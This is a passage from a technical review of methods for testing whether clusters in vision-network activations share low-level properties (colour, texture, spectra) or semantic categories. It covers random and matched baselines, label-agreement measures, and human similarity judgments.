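The slope also depends on how it is calculated. Redies and colleagues compared three research groups' methods on 1,000 photographs, and the results correlated at only 0.77 to 0.84. One method excludes frequencies below 10 and above 256 cycles per image. A patch 50 pixels wide can contain at most 25 cycles, so that method would fit its line to a narrow band from 10 to 25. Cropping also adds false horizontal and vertical energy, because the transform treats the patch as if it repeated endlessly and opposite borders rarely match. Fading the patch out towards its borders reduces this effect.

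*Gabor filters* measure frequency and orientation locally. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges, and it responds where the image contains similar stripes. Researchers usually apply two copies, with the stripes of one shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and combine the responses:

*E* = *r*₁² + *r*₂²

The result, *Gabor energy*, stays about the same when the stripes in the image shift slightly. Four orientations at four frequencies, for example, give 16 numbers per position. Cells early in the visual system respond similarly to these filters, and many trained networks have similar filters in their first layer. Gabor energy is therefore probably the closest of these descriptors to what an early layer computes.

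Gabor energy averaged over a patch is roughly a smoothed version of the power spectrum, so including both would count the same information twice. Gabor energy adds information the spectrum lacks only if the researcher records how it varies across the patch. It also rises with contrast, so two photographs of the same fabric, one in bright light and one in haze, can get different values unless the researcher divides by the total energy.

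A related descriptor measures how evenly edges are spread over orientations. *Statistical Image Properties in Works from the Prinzhorn Collection* computes this as an entropy over 24 directions, which reaches its maximum of about 4.585 when all directions are equally strong. A picture of gravel scores high. Pictures of railings and window blinds both score low, and the entropy can't distinguish them because it doesn't record which direction dominates.

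### Texture statistics

Two patches can contain the same mix of frequencies and orientations and still have different textures. In a woven basket, fine strands run horizontally in one square and vertically in the next. An average over the patch shows that both directions are present but not that they alternate. The *Portilla–Simoncelli statistics* include relationships such as this alternation. *Processing of visual statistics of naturalistic videos in macaque visual areas* (Hatanaka, Inagaki and colleagues, 2022) describes them as consisting of properties of the brightness histogram, the outputs of Gabor-like filters, and correlations between the outputs at different positions, orientations and scales.

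Okada and Motoyoshi (2021), in *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis*, relate these statistics to two spectra. One describes how brightness varies across the image, as above. The other describes how the filters' energy varies, which would capture the alternating squares of the basket. When they kept both spectra of a natural texture and randomised the phases, the result looked similar to the original.

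The full set has about 700 statistics, which is a problem when a cluster has only 40 members. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* described 320 images using a version with 740 parameters. To avoid having more parameters than images, the study reduced each group of statistics with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few combinations that preserve most of the variation. The first two components of one group, the correlations between filter energies, best distinguished types of texture. A researcher who does this for clusters should compute the components from all the patches, not only the cluster members, so that every group of patches is measured on the same scale.

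The Portilla–Simoncelli set of statistics is large but incomplete. *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* notes that the set's designers picked the statistics by hand and that the set seems to miss long contours and boundaries. A cluster that depends on the outline of a leaf could therefore fail a texture test. In *Invariant texture perception is harder with synthetic textures*, people had to match textures lit from overhead with the same textures lit from the side. They did worse with artificial textures that had the same Portilla–Simoncelli statistics as the originals, so the statistics must leave out something that people use to match textures across changes in lighting. A test based on these statistics may therefore count the same bark in morning and midday light as two textures.

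Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023) class texture as a mid-level property in *A Texture Statistics Encoding Model Reveals Hierarchical Feature Selectivity*, as do Karapetian and colleagues. A report should therefore list shared texture separately from shared colour or edge density.

### Colour

Image files usually store colour as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). The distance between two RGB values is a poor measure of how different the colours look. Two greens can look nearly alike even though they are as far apart as two darker colours that look clearly different. A *perceptually uniform* colour space rearranges the colours so that equal distances correspond roughly to equally visible differences. The best-known example, CIELAB, has one coordinate for lightness, one running from green to magenta and one from blue to yellow.

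Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, tested a newer colour space, JzAzBz, against people's judgments. A hundred participants saw two pairs of coloured tiles at a time and chose the pair with the more similar colours. Distances in JzAzBz predicted the majority's choice in 73 per cent of 200 comparisons, where guessing would give 50, so even a perceptually uniform space only approximates what people see. The researchers had selected most of the pairs because two algorithms disagreed about them, so typical pairs are probably easier to predict.

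The simplest colour descriptor is the patch's average colour, but a patch that is half blue and half yellow can average out to grey. Nadler and colleagues avoided this by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the full distributions of colour in two images. This measure is zero if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum whenever they have no colours in common, so orange is as far from red as from blue. Both descriptors are worth reporting, but neither records where the colours are, and both change with the light, so a white wall at sunset counts as orange.

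### Comparing a cluster with random groups

The descriptors have different units, so the researcher first *standardises* them by subtracting the average of each descriptor over all patches in the collection and dividing by its standard deviation. Each patch *i* then has a list of standardised values *x*ᵢ. The distance between two patches is the straight-line distance between their lists, and the average over all pairs in a cluster of *n* members is

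*D* = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) · Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ⱼ₎ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖

A small *D* means that the members look alike, but there is no fixed cutoff for "small". The researcher therefore draws many random groups of the same size from the same collection of patches and computes *D* for each.

Suppose a cluster of 40 patches has a mean distance of 2.1 across its 780 pairs. For 1,000 random groups of 40 patches, the mean distances average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio is 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.70, so the cluster's members are on average 30 per cent closer together than random patches. The *z*-score, which expresses the difference in standard deviations, is (2.1 − 3.0) / 0.1 = −9. If none of the random groups has a mean distance as low as 2.1, the *p*-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. More random groups could make it smaller, but converting the *z*-score into a much smaller probability would rely on an assumption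 about the shape of the distribution that nobody has checked that far from the mean.

The ratio measures how alike the members of a cluster are. The *z*-score measures how unlikely such closeness is by chance, which depends heavily on the size of the cluster, so in large clusters almost any slight resemblance is statistically significant. With 4,000 patches instead of 40, the standard deviation of the random groups would shrink to about 0.01. A mean distance of 2.91 would then also give a *z*-score of −9, although the members would be only 3 per cent closer than random patches.

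A combined distance also does not show which property the members share. Suppose the invented example used five unrelated descriptors: edge density, spectral slope and the three CIELAB coordinates. A ratio of 0.70 could mean that the members vary 30 per cent less than usual on all five. It could also mean that they share only colour, varying less than half as much as usual in colour but as much as random patches in edge density and spectral slope. The researcher should therefore repeat the test for each property separately and correct for the number of tests.

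Doing so also stops one property from dominating the others. If a single distance combined 700 texture statistics with three colour coordinates, colour would hardly affect the result. Even short lists contain measures that overlap. In the photographs that Redies and colleagues analysed, edge density correlated at 0.85 with another measure of complexity based on changes in lightness and colour, so using both would give edges nearly double weight.

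The random groups also have to be comparable to the cluster in other ways. Patches from the same photograph, or from duplicates of it, will be close together simply because they share a source. Using one patch per photograph and removing duplicates solves this. The random patches should come from positions where the layer was active, because patches from arbitrary positions would include a lot of empty sky and wall. A stricter test uses random groups matched to the cluster by category, which shows whether the cluster's members look more alike than their subjects alone would predict.

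The average distance can also miss a cluster with two distinct looks. If half the members are bright red and half are bright blue, the average distance may be as large as in a random group. Comparing each member only with its few nearest neighbours in the cluster would reveal the two halves.

### Nearest neighbours at different depths

A related test examines a network's layers rather than particular clusters. For a given image, it finds the images with the most similar activations and counts how many share a low-level property with it. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) applied this test to four networks. ViT, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, learned to classify photographs. DINOv2 learned from images without category labels, partly by imitating another network, and iGPT learned to predict each pixel of an image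 from the previous ones.

The researchers measured three properties in 2,000 photographs: edge density, using a Canny detector; colour warmth, as the balance between red and blue; and texture, approximated by how much the brightness changes from pixel to pixel varied. For each property they picked the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images. This gave nine groups, with some images in more than one. They then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it. If the images were arranged at random, 15.2 per cent of neighbours would match.

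In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48 per cent of neighbours matched, or about five in ten instead of one or two. The share fell substantially in the later layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2. In iGPT it rose to 51 per cent in the middle layer and then declined slightly. When analysed separately from the other properties, colour was important in every network, especially iGPT. Edges and texture mattered less in the early layers of iGPT than in those of the other networks, but became more important with depth.

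In another example, they searched 100,000 images for the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog. In the early layers, the neighbours in all four networks had green natural backgrounds, often lawns. In the late layers of ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, the neighbours were all dogs. DINOv2's dogs were still outdoors, mostly on grass, while some of ConvNeXt's were on logs or wooden floors. In iGPT's late layers, the neighbours had no clear subject in common.

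Mahaut and Baroni also compared the names people gave to the objects in neighbouring images, and by this measure DINOv2's late layers were strongly semantic as well as strongly low-level. So low-level similarity doesn't have to fade as semantic similarity grows. In a late layer of DINOv2, many clusters would probably pass the distance test for shared colour or edges, including clusters whose members are similar because of what they depict. It therefore helps to compare a cluster's ratio with those of other clusters in the same layer as well as with random groups.

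The researchers suggest that the training task explains the pattern. A classifier can discard colour once it has identified the object, while predicting the next pixel depends on nearby colours. This is plausible, but the four networks also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task.

The three measures are also crude. Colour warmth compares only red with blue, so a pure green has the same warmth as grey, and the measure could miss the green that the plants share. Edge density and the texture measure overlap because both depend on changes in brightness. The researchers measured entire images, which suits a question about overall similarity but would work poorly for a cluster that depends on a small patch.

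### Colour clusters from an algorithm and from networks

Nadler and colleagues tested whether networks group images by colour as well as an algorithm designed to capture colour. Their algorithm applied wavelets, small wave-like filters similar to Gabor filters, to the three colour channels of an image and produced 48 numbers. They compared it with a convolutional classifier, a vision transformer classifier, and a convolutional network trained to transfer the style of one picture to another. They used *k*-means to sort the images into about ten clusters based on activations from the last or next-to-last layer of each network.

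The researchers used three sets of images. Each image in the first set had vertical stripes in two random colours. The second set contained "colorgrams", each the average of the top 100 Google Images results for a common word, which leaves a blur of colour. The third set, CIFAR-10, contained small photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers placed each image in the JzAzBz colour space according to its average colour and drew the smallest convex region around each cluster. Their score was the share of images that fell inside the region of exactly one cluster. A score of 1 means every cluster has its own part of colour space, and low scores mean the clusters overlap. They also computed the score for 100 random clusterings.

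| Source of the clusters | Stripes | Colorgrams | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet algorithm | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Convolutional classifier | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Style-transfer network | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Vision transformer | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Random clusters | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The wavelet algorithm separated the colours far better than any network on the two simple sets. It worked in the same colour space that the researchers used for scoring, but this explains little of the difference, since a version that used RGB values still scored 0.76 and 0.84. On real photographs every method scored low, and the style-transfer network did best.

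The study describes the style-transfer network as no better than chance on both stripes and colorgrams. Its stripe score fits that description, but its colorgram score of 0.48 is far above the random score of 0.06. A second measure, the average colour similarity of images in the same cluster, did put the network at chance level on the colorgrams. The two measures may disagree because the first rewards uneven clusters. If one cluster contains nearly all the images, most of them lie only in that cluster's region, whatever their colours. Random groups should therefore have the same sizes as the clusters they are compared with.

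The negative result for broad clusters doesn't rule out an effect of colour in finer ones, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Mahaut and Baroni's finding that colour affected which images were neighbours in every network. Ten clusters for 1,000 images are very broad, while an image's ten nearest neighbours are a small, close group. A network could place images of similar colour next to each other within each region of its activation space and still divide the regions by something else. Nadler and colleagues noticed that the networks often grouped images by shapes such as circles or textures such as checks, regardless of colour.

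### Why a shared property may not explain the grouping

A cluster can pass the test for colour, meaning its members have more similar colours than random patches do, even if the network didn't group them by colour. Nadler and colleagues also ran their wavelet algorithm on greyscale versions of the images. On the stripe images, members of the resulting clusters were more alike in colour than members of the style-transfer network's clusters, even though that network received colour images. The greyscale algorithm couldn't use hue, so it grouped images by brightness. Images of similar brightness tended to have similar colours, partly because lightness is one of the coordinates that define a colour.

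Any property that varies with colour, including the subject of the picture, can have the same effect, so the causal claim still needs a test with altered images, such as filtered ones. Failing the distance test is also inconclusive, because the cluster's members may share a visual property that none of the descriptors measures, such as a long curved outline.

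## Measuring shared semantic content

A program can measure the colour of the green-plants cluster from the pixels alone, but measuring whether its members have similar meanings requires outside information about what each image depicts, usually category labels assigned by people. The simplest measures count how often members of a cluster have the same label. Others take into account how closely related the labels are, or use people's judgments of similarity instead of labels.

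### Purity and mutual information

The *purity* of a cluster is the share of its members that have its most common label. If 30 of 40 images show dogs, the purity is 0.75. For a whole set of clusters, the formula is

purity = (1/*N*) Σₖ maxₗ *n*ₖₗ

where *N* is the number of images and *n*ₖₗ is the number of images in cluster *k* with label *l*. A purity of 0.75 is impressive if dogs make up 5 per cent of the collection, but not if they make up 70 per cent. Purity also tends to rise as clusters get smaller, and a cluster of one image is always pure.

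Mutual information takes all the labels in a cluster into account. It measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label. This uncertainty is the *entropy* of the labels,

*H*(*L*) = −Σₗ *p*ₗ log₂ *p*ₗ

where *p*ₗ is the share of images with label *l*. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information *I* is the entropy of the labels minus the average entropy that remains within the clusters, with larger clusters counting for more. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, used a normalised version:

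NMI = *I*(*C*; *L*) / √(*H*(*C*) · *H*(*L*))

Here *H*(*C*) is the entropy of the cluster assignments. NMI is 0 when the clusters carry no information about the labels, and 1 when each assignment is predictable from the other. The paper incorrectly describes predictability in one direction as enough for an NMI of 1.

NMI also depends on the number of clusters, because many small clusters match any labels fairly well by accident. *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) corrects for this:

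AMI = (*I* − *E*) / (½(*H*(*C*) + *H*(*L*)) − *E*)

where *E* is the average mutual information after shuffling the labels among the images. The table applies the three measures to an invented collection of 50 dogs and 50 ferns.

| Clusters | Purity | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for dogs, one for ferns | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of 25 dogs, two of 25 ferns | 1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 50 random pairs | 0.75 | 0.21 | about 0 |
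| 100 single images | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |

Putting every image in its own cluster gives perfect purity and a higher normalized mutual information (NMI) than grouping images into random pairs, though neither grouping depends on the labels. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for chance and is near zero for both. But AMI also lowers the score for splitting the dog images into two clusters, which may be unfair if the network separates, say, puppies from adult dogs.

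*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) reports very similar trends for purity and AMI, as one would expect when comparing layers or networks with the same number of clusters. The choice of measure matters more when the number of clusters varies, as it does with HDBSCAN.

NMI and AMI each summarise an entire set of clusters, so they can hide large differences between individual clusters. A researcher can test a single cluster by shuffling the labels many times and recording how often its purity is at least as high as the observed value. As with colour, a large cluster can pass this permutation test with only a slight excess of one label, so the researcher should also report the cluster's purity and that label's share of the collection.

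### The choice of labels

Purity measures only the share of items in a cluster that have its most common label, so a high score is evidence of semantic content only if the labels are semantic. The five photographs in the green-plants cluster all show different species, so the cluster's purity is 0.2 when the labels are species. Its purity is 1 when the label is "plant", but it is also 1 when the labels are colours, because all five are green.

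Some label sets mix appearance and meaning by design. BREEDS, a reorganised part of ImageNet, puts categories in the same broad class only if they share some visual information, so the members of a cluster that matches one of these classes probably share some of their appearance as well as their meaning. WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words in a hierarchy from general to specific, has some abstract groups, such as "covering", which includes both umbrellas and roofs. A cluster of umbrellas and roofs would be better evidence of semantic structure, because they mainly share a purpose.

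Nguyen and Kornblith used BREEDS to test whether networks recover categories they were not trained on. They trained classifiers only on the broad classes, clustered the images within each class, and compared the clusters with the original, narrower ImageNet categories. They allowed between one and ten clusters per narrow category. Agreement was low but above zero. They then assigned the narrow categories to broad classes at random and trained the networks again, and the clusters matched the narrow categories much better. They suggest that a network learns separate features for each narrow category when the members of a broad class have little in common visually.

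The images and narrow categories were the same in both cases, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a network groups images by low-level properties. The network may have learned only the features that members of a broad class share, because its training task did not require finer distinctions. A network can also contain category information that its clusters don't reflect. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of successive layers became more accurate almost steadily with depth, while the agreement between clusters and categories rose and fell from layer to layer. When the researchers trained the same kind of network several times, the scores were similar but the clusters contained very different images. Two networks with the same AMI may therefore need separate interpretations.

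An earlier example shows how agreement varies with the level of the hierarchy and the subject. DeepCluster, which Caron and colleagues introduced in 2018, alternates between clustering a network's activations with *k*-means and training the network to predict each image's cluster. NMI with the ImageNet labels increased during training, even though the network never received them. For categories at several levels of ImageNet's WordNet-based hierarchy, the researchers counted how many of each category's images were in clusters where more than 70 per cent of members belonged to that category. A cluster of assorted dogs could count as pure for "dog" and "animal" but not for any breed.

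The share of images in pure clusters varied greatly between categories and was highest for animals and plants. The network may have learned something about animals and plants as semantic categories, or it may have grouped the images by distinctive textures such as fur and leaves. Colour can't explain the clusters, because the researchers had removed it from the images with a filter that emphasises edges.

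Networks trained on other tasks can form clusters that match object labels poorly. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, trained a network to remove noise from ImageNet photographs without using the labels. They averaged each of the 512 channels at the end of the network's middle block over all positions, then clustered the images by these averages using *k*-means. One cluster contained various round objects, another athletes or dogs on grass, and another sea creatures against a blue background. The clusters grouped dogs by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced rather than make. Images in a cluster shared the overall layout of the scene and details such as textures, but often belonged to different ImageNet categories.

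The researchers also started *k*-means from the centres of the ImageNet categories, and it still moved to similar clusters. So the categories are not the groups that this algorithm finds most compact, though a classifier might still recover them from the activations. Low scores against object labels also don't mean that a cluster has no semantic content. A cluster of sea creatures has a semantic description and would score better with broader labels. A cluster of athletes and dogs on grass is harder to describe as one kind of thing, and the grass is a simpler explanation for the grouping.

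Labels at several levels of generality are worth trying, as are labels for function and type of scene. As with descriptors, trying more labels makes an accidental match more likely, so the permutation test should repeat the whole search on each shuffled set of labels and keep the best score. If the members are patches, the labels have to describe the patches, not the whole photographs.

### How closely related the labels are

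Purity treats a cluster of spaniels, wolves and foxes as no better than one of spaniels, drums and lettuces. *Wu–Palmer similarity* distinguishes them by comparing the positions of two labels in the WordNet hierarchy:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = 2*d*(*p*) / (*d*(*a*) + *d*(*b*))

where *d* is depth in the hierarchy, counted from 1 at the top, and *p* is the most specific category that includes both *a* and *b*. Take a simplified hierarchy with "thing" at depth 1, "living thing" at 2, "animal" and "plant" at 3, and "dog", "cat" and "fern" at 4. A dog and a cat are both animals, so their similarity is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A dog and a fern are both living things, which gives 0.5. If "drum" is also at depth 4 but shares only "thing" with a dog, their similarity is 0.25.

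One can then compare the average over all pairs in a cluster with the average in random groups of the same size, as with the distance between descriptors. The result depends on how the hierarchy is built. WordNet divides some subjects more finely than others, so equally specific categories can be at different depths, a problem that BREEDS tries to correct. A hierarchy based on kinds of things also places a fern far from a watering can, although the two are often found together in gardens.

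Text embeddings can capture links of this sort. An *embedding* is a vector that a trained model assigns to an input. A language model such as BERT, trained only on text, tends to assign similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The researcher computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of category names in the cluster, then averages the results. Because the model has never received an image, two categories can't be similar just because their photographs have the same background. Appearance can still affect the embeddings, since people write about yellow lemons and yellow bananas. Ambiguous names also cause errors. "Bat" may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so the name needs a short definition beside it.

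Mahner, Lam and colleagues used both BERT embeddings and Wu–Palmer similarities for the 1,854 object categories in THINGS. Each method gives one vector per category, so all 12 photographs of ferns get the same vector, whether they show a forest floor or a pot on a white table. These measures can show that a cluster's categories are related, but not why the cluster includes some fern photographs and not others.

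Image–text models such as CLIP address this problem by giving each photograph its own embedding, but these embeddings can reflect appearance as well as meaning. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, which describe colours, materials, backgrounds and styles as well as objects. Encoding the red in "a red bus in the snow" helps to find the right caption, so two photographs can have similar embeddings because both are red or both show snow. CLIP's embeddings of category names don't fully solve this, because they were trained to align with images too. Since a cluster with high CLIP similarity may share meaning, appearance or both, a text-only measure should accompany any use of CLIP.

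### Category consistency for graded dimensions

For a graded dimension, the counterpart of purity is *category consistency* (*η*²), the share of variance in the loadings that category membership explains.

Let *w*ₗⱼ be the loading of image *j* in category *l*, *m*ₗ the average loading in that category, and *m* the average over all images. Each image's deviation from the overall average has two parts:

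*w*ₗⱼ − *m* = (*m*ₗ − *m*) + (*w*ₗⱼ − *m*ₗ)

Squaring both sides and adding up over all images gives the squares of the two parts plus a term for their product. The product term is zero, because the deviations from a category's own average always add up to zero. With *J* images in each category, this leaves

Σₗⱼ (*w*ₗⱼ − *m*)² = Σₗ *J*(*m*ₗ − *m*)² + Σₗⱼ (*w*ₗⱼ − *m*ₗ)²

or total variation = variation between categories + variation within categories. Category consistency is then

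*η*² = between / total

Suppose three photographs of ferns have loadings of 5, 6 and 7, and three of drums have loadings of 1, 2 and 3. The category averages are 6 and 2, and the overall average is 4. The variation between categories is 3 × (6 − 4)² + 3 × (2 − 4)² = 24. Within each category it is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the total is 24 + 2 + 2 = 28 and *η*² is 24/28, or about 0.86. If the loadings are instead 1, 4 and 7 for both the ferns and the drums, both averages are 4, so the variation between categories is zero and *η*² is too. The dimension might then reflect something that varies among photographs of either object, such as how dark the background is.

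Even random loadings give an *η*² above zero on average, because the averages of small groups differ by chance. With 12 images in a category, the variance of the category averages is about a twelfth of the variance of single loadings, so the chance level in the study by Mahner, Lam and colleagues is 1,854 / 22,248, or about 0.08. The exact expected value is (*C* − 1) / (*N* − 1) for *C* categories and *N* images. In the example with two categories of three images, this is 1/5, so an *η*² of 0.2 would be at chance there but well above chance in THINGS.

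Category membership explained about 78 per cent of the variance in the tenth of dimensions that recurred most across the 162 networks, and about 29 per cent in the tenth that recurred least. The lower figure is more than three times the chance level, although people found no common property in most of the least recurrent dimensions. Those dimensions may contain some category information that isn't visible in their top images.

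A high *η*² does not mean that the categories with high loadings are related to each other. A dimension with high loadings for all ferns, all drums and all wrenches, and zero for everything else, would have an *η*² close to 1. A second check, with WordNet or text embeddings, is needed to show whether those categories have anything in common. A low *η*² does not rule out semantic content. "Being held by a person" is semantic, but it applies to some photographs of a drum and not to others, so loadings on a dimension for it would vary within categories.

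### Human similarity judgments

Asking people how similar two images are avoids having to choose a list of labels. If people judge the members of a cluster to be more similar than random images, the grouping matches something people notice. But people can notice both appearance and meaning, and an ordinary similarity rating doesn't record which they used.

There is good evidence that meaning plays a large part in how people judge images. When people judged photographs from 48 categories of objects and scenes, their judgments separated man-made things from natural ones and grouped related categories, such as forms of transport. Responses to the same photographs in high-level visual cortex largely lacked these groups and mainly separated faces and bodies from everything else. The judgments corresponded best to the top layer of a deep network, and the brain responses to its middle layers. In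 *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, deep networks explained 16 people's judgments of 92 objects better than feature-based models did, but no better than category-based models.

Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016), in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, cite evidence that both visual features and category membership affect similarity judgments. *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* compared similarity ratings of 100 photographs with brain activity predicted by a model. The average correlation was 0.36 for late visual regions and 0.28 for early ones, which respond mainly to simple properties such as edges. People may have used these properties directly to judge similarity, or the early regions may correlate with the ratings only because things of the same kind tend to look alike.

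Mahner, Lam and colleagues used untrained networks to predict people's choices in the odd-one-out task. The predictions were right 35.2 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing and 43.8 per cent for trained networks. This suggests that the image structure that passes through random filters predicts human judgments slightly better than chance, even though the untrained networks have not learned any categories.

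The balance between appearance and meaning also depends on the task. Pitchford, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues (2024) found in *The contribution of features, shape, and semantics to object similarity* that ratings of visual similarity followed shape and internal features but not meaning. When people searched for target objects among objects of a different kind, similarity in shape and similarity in meaning both helped predict their behaviour. The two results need not conflict, because only the first task asked people about appearance. A study reporting agreement with "human similarity" therefore has to specify what people were asked to do.

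The same study offers a way to separate the two influences. The researchers measured similarity of shape by showing people silhouettes, similarity of internal features by showing greyscale objects with the overall shape distorted, and similarity of meaning by showing pairs of words without pictures. Anyone testing a cluster could compare its members using similar ratings. Word pairs are the best of the three for measuring semantic content, though people may still picture a lemon when they rate the word "lemon". Like text embeddings, word pairs can't distinguish two photographs of the same kind of object.

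### Category agreement with a low-level cause

High category agreement shows that cluster membership carries information about what the images depict, but that information can come from any property that differs between categories, including a low-level one. If a network groups images by yellowness and lemons are the only yellow things in the collection, the lemon cluster will be perfectly pure. Adding tennis balls and yellow taxis would lower the purity without any change to the network. A category score is therefore most informative when the collection contains images that look alike but belong to different categories.

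An untrained network can match some categories. Caron and colleagues found that a network with random weights performed quite well at retrieving the nearest neighbours of a sunset photograph, which they attribute to the image's simple low-level structure. In a collection with "sunset" as a label, such a network could achieve high purity without having learned anything about sunsets.

Agreement on unfamiliar categories is open to the same doubt. Nguyen and Kornblith found that networks trained on everyday photographs could largely recover the land-use categories of aerial images, even though at most one of the 21 categories overlapped with the training data. Some of the features these networks learned evidently transfer to aerial images. But forests, fields and car parks also differ in texture when seen from above, so the networks may have recovered the categories without any features specific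 to land use.

The shared property can also be an object that happens to accompany the category. Nguyen and Kornblith describe an earlier analysis of chest X-rays in which clustering revealed a large group of patients with chest drains among those diagnosed with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which the drains are used to treat. This cluster would be pure when measured against the diagnosis, but a network that detects the drain would miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

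A useful baseline is to cluster the same images by colour, edges and texture alone, using the same number of clusters. If these clusters' AMI with the labels is close to that of the network's clusters, low-level similarity is enough to produce the observed agreement. If it is much lower, the measured properties don't account for the agreement, but shape or a texture that the descriptors miss still could.

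## Separating the two when they occur together

A cluster can pass tests for both shared visual properties and shared category, because things of the same kind tend to look alike. Either result alone would then seem to explain the grouping.

This overlap persists even when researchers choose images without regard to what they show. *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex* selected photographs of scenes purely by their orientations and spatial frequencies. The ten resulting clusters still differed in the objects they contained. Clusters with more similar image properties also tended to contain more similar objects, though the correlation of 0.29 was of borderline statistical significance. This correlation is between cluster averages, so the correlation for single photographs could differ.

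The overlap is harder to avoid in collections that contain several pictures of the same thing. Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) recorded how neurons in two monkeys responded to 213 pictures, which included at least two examples of most objects. They sorted the pictures by meaning, by shape and by low-level properties such as brightness. They then trained classifiers to recognise the members of each category from the neurons' activity, and tested them on pictures left out of the training. The classifiers beat chance for all 11 semantic categories, 13 of the 15 shape categories and all 8 low-level categories, so a test of any one of the three explanations alone would have strongly supported it.

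Even a modest correlation can produce a misleading result. Suppose a network groups images by greenness alone, and greenness correlates at 0.3 with the amount of plant material in an image. If the 40 members of a cluster average two standard deviations above the mean in greenness, they will average about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in plant material. The averages of random groups of 40 have a standard deviation of 1/√40, or about 0.16. The test for plants would therefore give a *z*-score of nearly 4, even though the network grouped the images only by greenness.

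### Matched random groups

The random groups in the distance test came from the whole collection, so they differed from the cluster in subject as well as in appearance. A *matched* random group has the same mix of categories as the cluster. If a cluster contains 30 ferns and 10 mosses, each matched group contains 30 ferns and 10 mosses drawn at random from the collection.

The invented cluster of 40 patches had a mean distance of 2.1, while ordinary random groups averaged 3.0. Suppose that groups matched by category average 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The *z*-score shrinks from −9 to (2.1 − 2.2) / 0.1 = −1, which could easily be chance. The network had no part in choosing the matched groups, yet they show 0.8 of the 0.9 difference between the cluster and ordinary random groups. Category therefore accounts for nearly all the visual similarity, since ferns and mosses look about this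 much alike anyway. If the matched groups had averaged 2.9, the *z*-score would be −8, and the cluster would contain ferns and mosses that look unusually alike, perhaps because they were all in deep shade.

A *z*-score of −1 doesn't prove that the network groups the patches by category, because a network that responds only to texture would give the same result if nearly all ferns and mosses have the same leafy texture. The researcher should therefore also run the reverse test, matching on visual descriptors and testing category. For each member of the cluster, a program finds the 20 or so images with the most similar descriptor values and picks one at random. Repeating this gives many groups that resemble the cluster in colour, edges and texture, whatever they depict.

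Suppose that 75 per cent of the cluster's members are ferns, compared with 5 per cent of the collection. If ferns make up 70 per cent of the visually matched groups, the measured properties almost fully predict the cluster's share of ferns. If ferns make up only 20 per cent of those groups, the cluster follows category much more closely than the measured properties predict.

If both tests leave something unexplained, the cluster is more uniform in appearance than its subjects predict and more uniform in subject than its appearance predicts. Both tests can also come out near zero when appearance and category are so closely correlated in the collection that matching images on one also matches them on the other. The researcher then needs images that break this correlation, such as green cloths and bare oaks, because more statistics won't help.

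The matches also have to be close. If the cluster contains the greenest images in the collection, the images matched to them will be slightly less green and may include fewer plants for that reason alone. Comparing the average descriptor values of the cluster and its matched groups would reveal this mismatch. Broad labels cause a similar problem, since groups matched only on "dog" may look more varied than a cluster of spaniels, and the researcher could mistake the effect of breed for a purely visual one.

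### Three rival groupings in monkey cortex

Baldassi and colleagues used a form of matching to compare semantic, shape and low-level explanations. They recorded from 94 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the monkey's object-recognition pathway. Earlier recordings from 674 cells there had suggested a semantic organisation, with a sharp division between animate and inanimate things.

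The semantic categories were conventional, such as birds, faces, tools and buildings. For the shape categories, the researchers ran the pictures through an object recognition model whose 24,451 output units respond to shape fragments over a range of positions and sizes. They sorted the outputs into 15 clusters with *k*-means. Each low-level category contained the 15 pictures with the highest or lowest luminance, contrast, area or aspect ratio. Area is how much of the frame the object fills, so a ball has a larger area than a guitar of the same length.

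The researchers also sorted the neural responses into 15 clusters with *k*-means and compared these with the three sets of categories. They scored each match by averaging the share of the category's pictures that were in the cluster and the share of the cluster's pictures that belonged to the category. For example, a cluster of 20 pictures that contains 8 of the 10 birds would score (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6 for the bird category. Averaged over 1,000 runs, about four clusters significantly matched a semantic category, about five a shape category and about three a low-level category.

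More than half of the clusters that matched a semantic category also matched a visual one, and the visual match was closer. The faces belonged to a larger group of round objects, and the fish to a larger group of long horizontal ones. Birds and four-limbed animals were the exceptions, because neither shape nor low-level properties accounted for their clusters. The researchers found no division between animate and inanimate things. When they sorted the pictures into only two clusters, the share of animate objects in each differed by about 7 percentage points, no more than chance would produce. A different algorithm, which built a tree of clusters, made its top split mainly by area.

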